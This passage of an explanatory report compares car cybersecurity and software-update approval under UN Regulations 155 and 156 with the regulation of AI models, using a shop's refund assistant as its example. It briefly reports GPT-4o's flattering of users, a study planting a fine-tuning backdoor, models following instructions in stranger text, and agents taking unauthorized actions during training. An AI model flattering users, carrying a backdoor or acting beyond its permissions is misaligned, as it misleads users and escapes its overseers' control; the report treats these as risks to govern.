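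Besides an incomplete risk assessment, UNECE requires the authority to refuse approval if the carmaker has left a known risk without proportionate protection, tested too little, or failed to secure the part of the car that runs other companies' apps. The authority must also refuse if it has received too little information to judge. Carmakers can't withhold information by citing trade secrets, because they have to disclose enough for a proper check and the authority keeps it confidential.

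The procedure still depends heavily on the carmaker's documentation, and authorities may differ in how strictly they read it. Each authority therefore has to tell the others its methods and minimum standards at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them, and the others can object. Splitting the work between authorities also causes problems. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a German report of a case where one authority had certified the company and another had approved the car. Germany proposed that a single authority do both. Britain replied in April 2026 that this would have huge consequences for carmakers that work with several authorities.

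### Monitoring and recall

After approval, the carmaker must keep looking for attacks and weaknesses in cars already on the road, using data and logs from the vehicles while respecting their owners' privacy. At least once a year, it must report what it found and confirm that its countermeasures still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate, and the company may then lose its vehicle approvals as well. The rules are vaguer about how quickly the carmaker must deal with serious threats, requiring only that it do so "within a reasonable timeframe".

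Withdrawing an approval does not fix the cars that people already own. Those need a recall, which today is often a software update. The update also changes the product, so somebody has to check that it works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings to its Autopilot driving assistant, and most owners received the change over the air. Four months later, the American regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough, because updated cars had crashed too.

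### A number for approved software

An authority approves a car as it was when examined, but a later software update can change the car. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of UN Regulation No. 156, addresses this by linking software to approvals through an identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the regulation concerned, such as No. 79 for steering. For each number, the carmaker keeps a register of all the relevant software versions and their checksums or hashes, before and after every update. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look up what should be installed.

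Before releasing an update, the carmaker has to answer and record roughly these questions:

1. Does the update affect any approved system, or a value on which its approval depends?
2. Does it add, change or switch on a function that was absent or inactive at approval, so that the old test results no longer cover the car?
3. Does it affect any other system that the car needs to operate safely?

An update that corrects a spelling mistake in a service menu changes nothing that the authority approved, so the software keeps its number. But if an update makes the emergency brakes engage later to reduce false alarms, it changes how an approved system performs, and the carmaker has to notify the authority. The authority then either decides that the existing approval still covers the car or asks for a new test report. If it extends the approval or grants a new one, the software gets a new number.

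If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must also be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state. The carmaker must make sure the driver can learn beforehand what the update will change.

The weak point is that the carmaker first judges whether an update is minor, and a company in a hurry has a reason to say it is. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers have traditionally scrutinised updates less than a system's first release. The register at least gives an authority evidence to check later. Regulators have since revised the regulation. A paper on the revision, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would require a number for every approval that a carmaker assesses during an update, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system.

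### Which changes to an assistant matter

The shop could apply the same three questions to the refund assistant. The table gives one reasonable set of answers.

| Change | Reopen the assessment? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model from the AI company | Yes | All tests of the assistant's decisions |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | Yes | The same tests, plus a check of the new training data |
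| New sentence in the system prompt | Usually | A comparison of old and new decisions |
| New tool, such as changing delivery addresses | Yes | Hazard ratings, attack analysis and permissions |
| Payment limit raised from 500 to 5,000 euros | Yes | Hazard ratings and approval rules |
| Spelling corrected on the page where staff review refunds | No | Ordinary software tests |

Fine-tuning may change every weight a little, so the shop should assume that new weights affect every decision until tests indicate otherwise. Prompts are readable, but their effects are also hard to predict. For example, a prompt telling the assistant to be warmer to customers might make it more generous with refunds.

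A new tool is easier to overlook because the model stays the same. If the tool lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a thief can try to redirect someone else's parcel. That hazard did not exist when the shop rated the old version.

Retesting doesn't have to take long. If the shop runs 2,000 stored emails through the old and new versions and their decisions differ on 60, employees only have to judge those 60. If the new version is wrong on 40 of them and the old one on 20, the new one is probably worse. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

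Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or purpose. Changes that the provider described in the first assessment do not count. This exemption is sensible, and the shop could similarly decide beforehand which edits to the prompt need only a quick comparison.

For general-purpose models, European Commission guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Computing power is a poor measure of a modification's danger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning with a few hundred examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

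### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and reckless plans. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began returning all users to the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

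OpenAI explained in unusual detail that it had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

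OpenAI assessed the update, so a rule requiring a new assessment whenever the weights change would not have prevented the mistake. The company lacked a test for the behaviour that went wrong and a rule that testers' doubts could stop a release. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch and to announce even subtle updates. These promises resemble the grounds for refusal in Regulation No. 155, except that the company that wants to release the model also decides whether to refuse approval.

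With an identification number, users could also have told which version had answered them, since the model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the episode. If the refund assistant's model became more eager to please in the same way, it might accept more doubtful claims, and the shop would look for the cause in its own emails and prompts. The shop should ask for a fixed version that changes only with the shop's agreement.

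OpenAI replaced the model for everyone in about a day because the model ran on central servers, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to mail USB sticks to Jeep owners.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a system is safe enough, which test results alone do not do. It connects a claim about safety to evidence through an argument. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking, have since adopted them.

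For the refund assistant, the main claim might be that no customer can obtain more than 500 euros in 30 days without an employee's review. The argument would be that money moves only through the payment service, which adds up each customer's refunds, and that the assistant cannot change the total. Each step needs evidence, such as a test in which two refunds arrive at the same moment. Writing the argument down also exposes gaps. For example, the first step is false if employees can also issue refunds through the bank's website.

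AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute have taken up the idea for their most capable models. Feakins and colleagues welcome this but argue that most of the resulting work assesses a model's safety too late. In their reading, developers train a model, test it, find no dangerous ability or behaviour, and conclude that they can release it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only part of the argument that an engine is safe.

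A safety case for the whole life of a model would start before training and continue after release until the developer retires the model. Before training, developers might remove text about weapons from the training data, or ask whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They also criticise a template from the institute's researchers because it offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

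Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first papers on safety cases for AI, concentrated on release decisions but noted that developers could adapt their method to decide whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues at the institute discuss steps during development and propose separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that depend on one another. The institute presents its templates as sketches that help reveal which evidence is missing, so judging them as finished cases is a little unfair. Google DeepMind has also extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models that precede any public release.

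Developers have a better reason for relying on late tests than critics acknowledge. As Khlaaf pointed out, a model's design does not determine what it learns, so many of its abilities can be discovered only by testing the trained model.

Recent events nevertheless support Feakins and colleagues. GPT-4o's flattery came from a choice about training rewards, and examining that choice in a safety case might have raised the question that the tests missed. A safety case that begins with release would also not have covered the roughly 30 incidents in 2026 in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation.

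### A part without a known car

The AI company cannot write a safety case about refunds for a model that it also sells to hospitals and game studios. Car suppliers face a similar problem when they sell the same chip or motor to many carmakers, and ISO 26262 offers them a method called the safety element out of context. The supplier assumes how customers will use the part, derives safety requirements from these assumptions, develops the part to meet them, and hands over the assumptions with the part. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, the carmaker has to change the car or have the part analysed again.

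This is the closest car counterpart to a general-purpose model. The AI company's list might include assumptions such as these:

- Text from strangers may reach the model, and it will sometimes follow instructions in that text.
- Other software limits any payment the model requests.
- A person reviews decisions that nobody can reverse.
- The customer tests the model in its own languages before using it.

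The shop could check this list in a day. It would find that the second assumption holds. The fourth does not hold if the shop has tested the assistant only in English while many customers write in German.

McDermid and colleagues find this method difficult in practice. Their example is the electric motor from the first section, where the effect of a failure depends on the motor's position in the car. If a motor that drives a single wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, while losing a motor that drives both rear wheels mainly slows it down. For a language model, ten yes-or-no questions about its use, such as whether it can spend money, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. The AI company can avoid analysing them all by assuming one answer to each question, but then its analysis covers only customers whose use matches every answer.

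General-purpose models therefore need a short list of assumptions that most customers can meet, and customers who can't meet them need their own analysis. AI companies' usage policies and the reports they publish with new models contain some of this material, but they mostly cover prohibited uses and the model's capabilities. They seldom specify which safeguards a customer has to build.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation No. 155, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, so they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers through contracts. In 2026, a UN working group set up a subgroup to develop approvals for individual components, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

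### What the law requires of AI

Few AI rules let an authority stop a product before its release, as car approval does in some countries. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in afterwards, mainly through recalls.

| Rule | Who checks before release | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 (in the EU) | A government authority | No approval, so no sale | For all new cars since July 2024 |
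| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself | Up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The provider itself | The same maximum | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer itself | Up to 1 million dollars per violation | Since January 2026 |
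| White House accord | The companies, with an outside auditor | None in law | Signed in September 2026 |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against poisoned data, tampered models, manipulated inputs and theft of confidential information, which closely match the attacks in this report. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The Act probably does not treat the refund assistant as high-risk, so no authority will approve the assistant or its updates.

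The model behind the assistant may fall under the duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models must adequately protect them and the computers they run on, and can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. No authority approves these models in advance, but the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Such an order would work for a model on the provider's own servers, but not for weights that people have downloaded.

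American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new or substantially modified model and describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not make them hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. California's privacy rules, however, require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses that handle a lot of personal data, and the largest must certify their first audit by April 2028. Such an audit might have found Cariad's exposed storage, but it is unlikely to examine whether a model pays refunds too readily.

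Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it matters how clear the frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. In many of the frameworks, the company writes that it "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to keep the wording vague. A carmaker has no such reason, because an approval authority must refuse approval if it has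 too little information.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor would still be an improvement for companies that have none, as long as the auditor can see the models and publish its findings.

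The shop can use a contract to get some of the protections the law does not give it, as carmakers do with their suppliers. It can ask the AI company for a month's notice of new weights, a chance to test them on its 2,000 stored emails first, and the right to keep the old version for a while if the new one does worse. If a small shop lacks the bargaining power to get all this, it should choose a supplier that already offers fixed versions.
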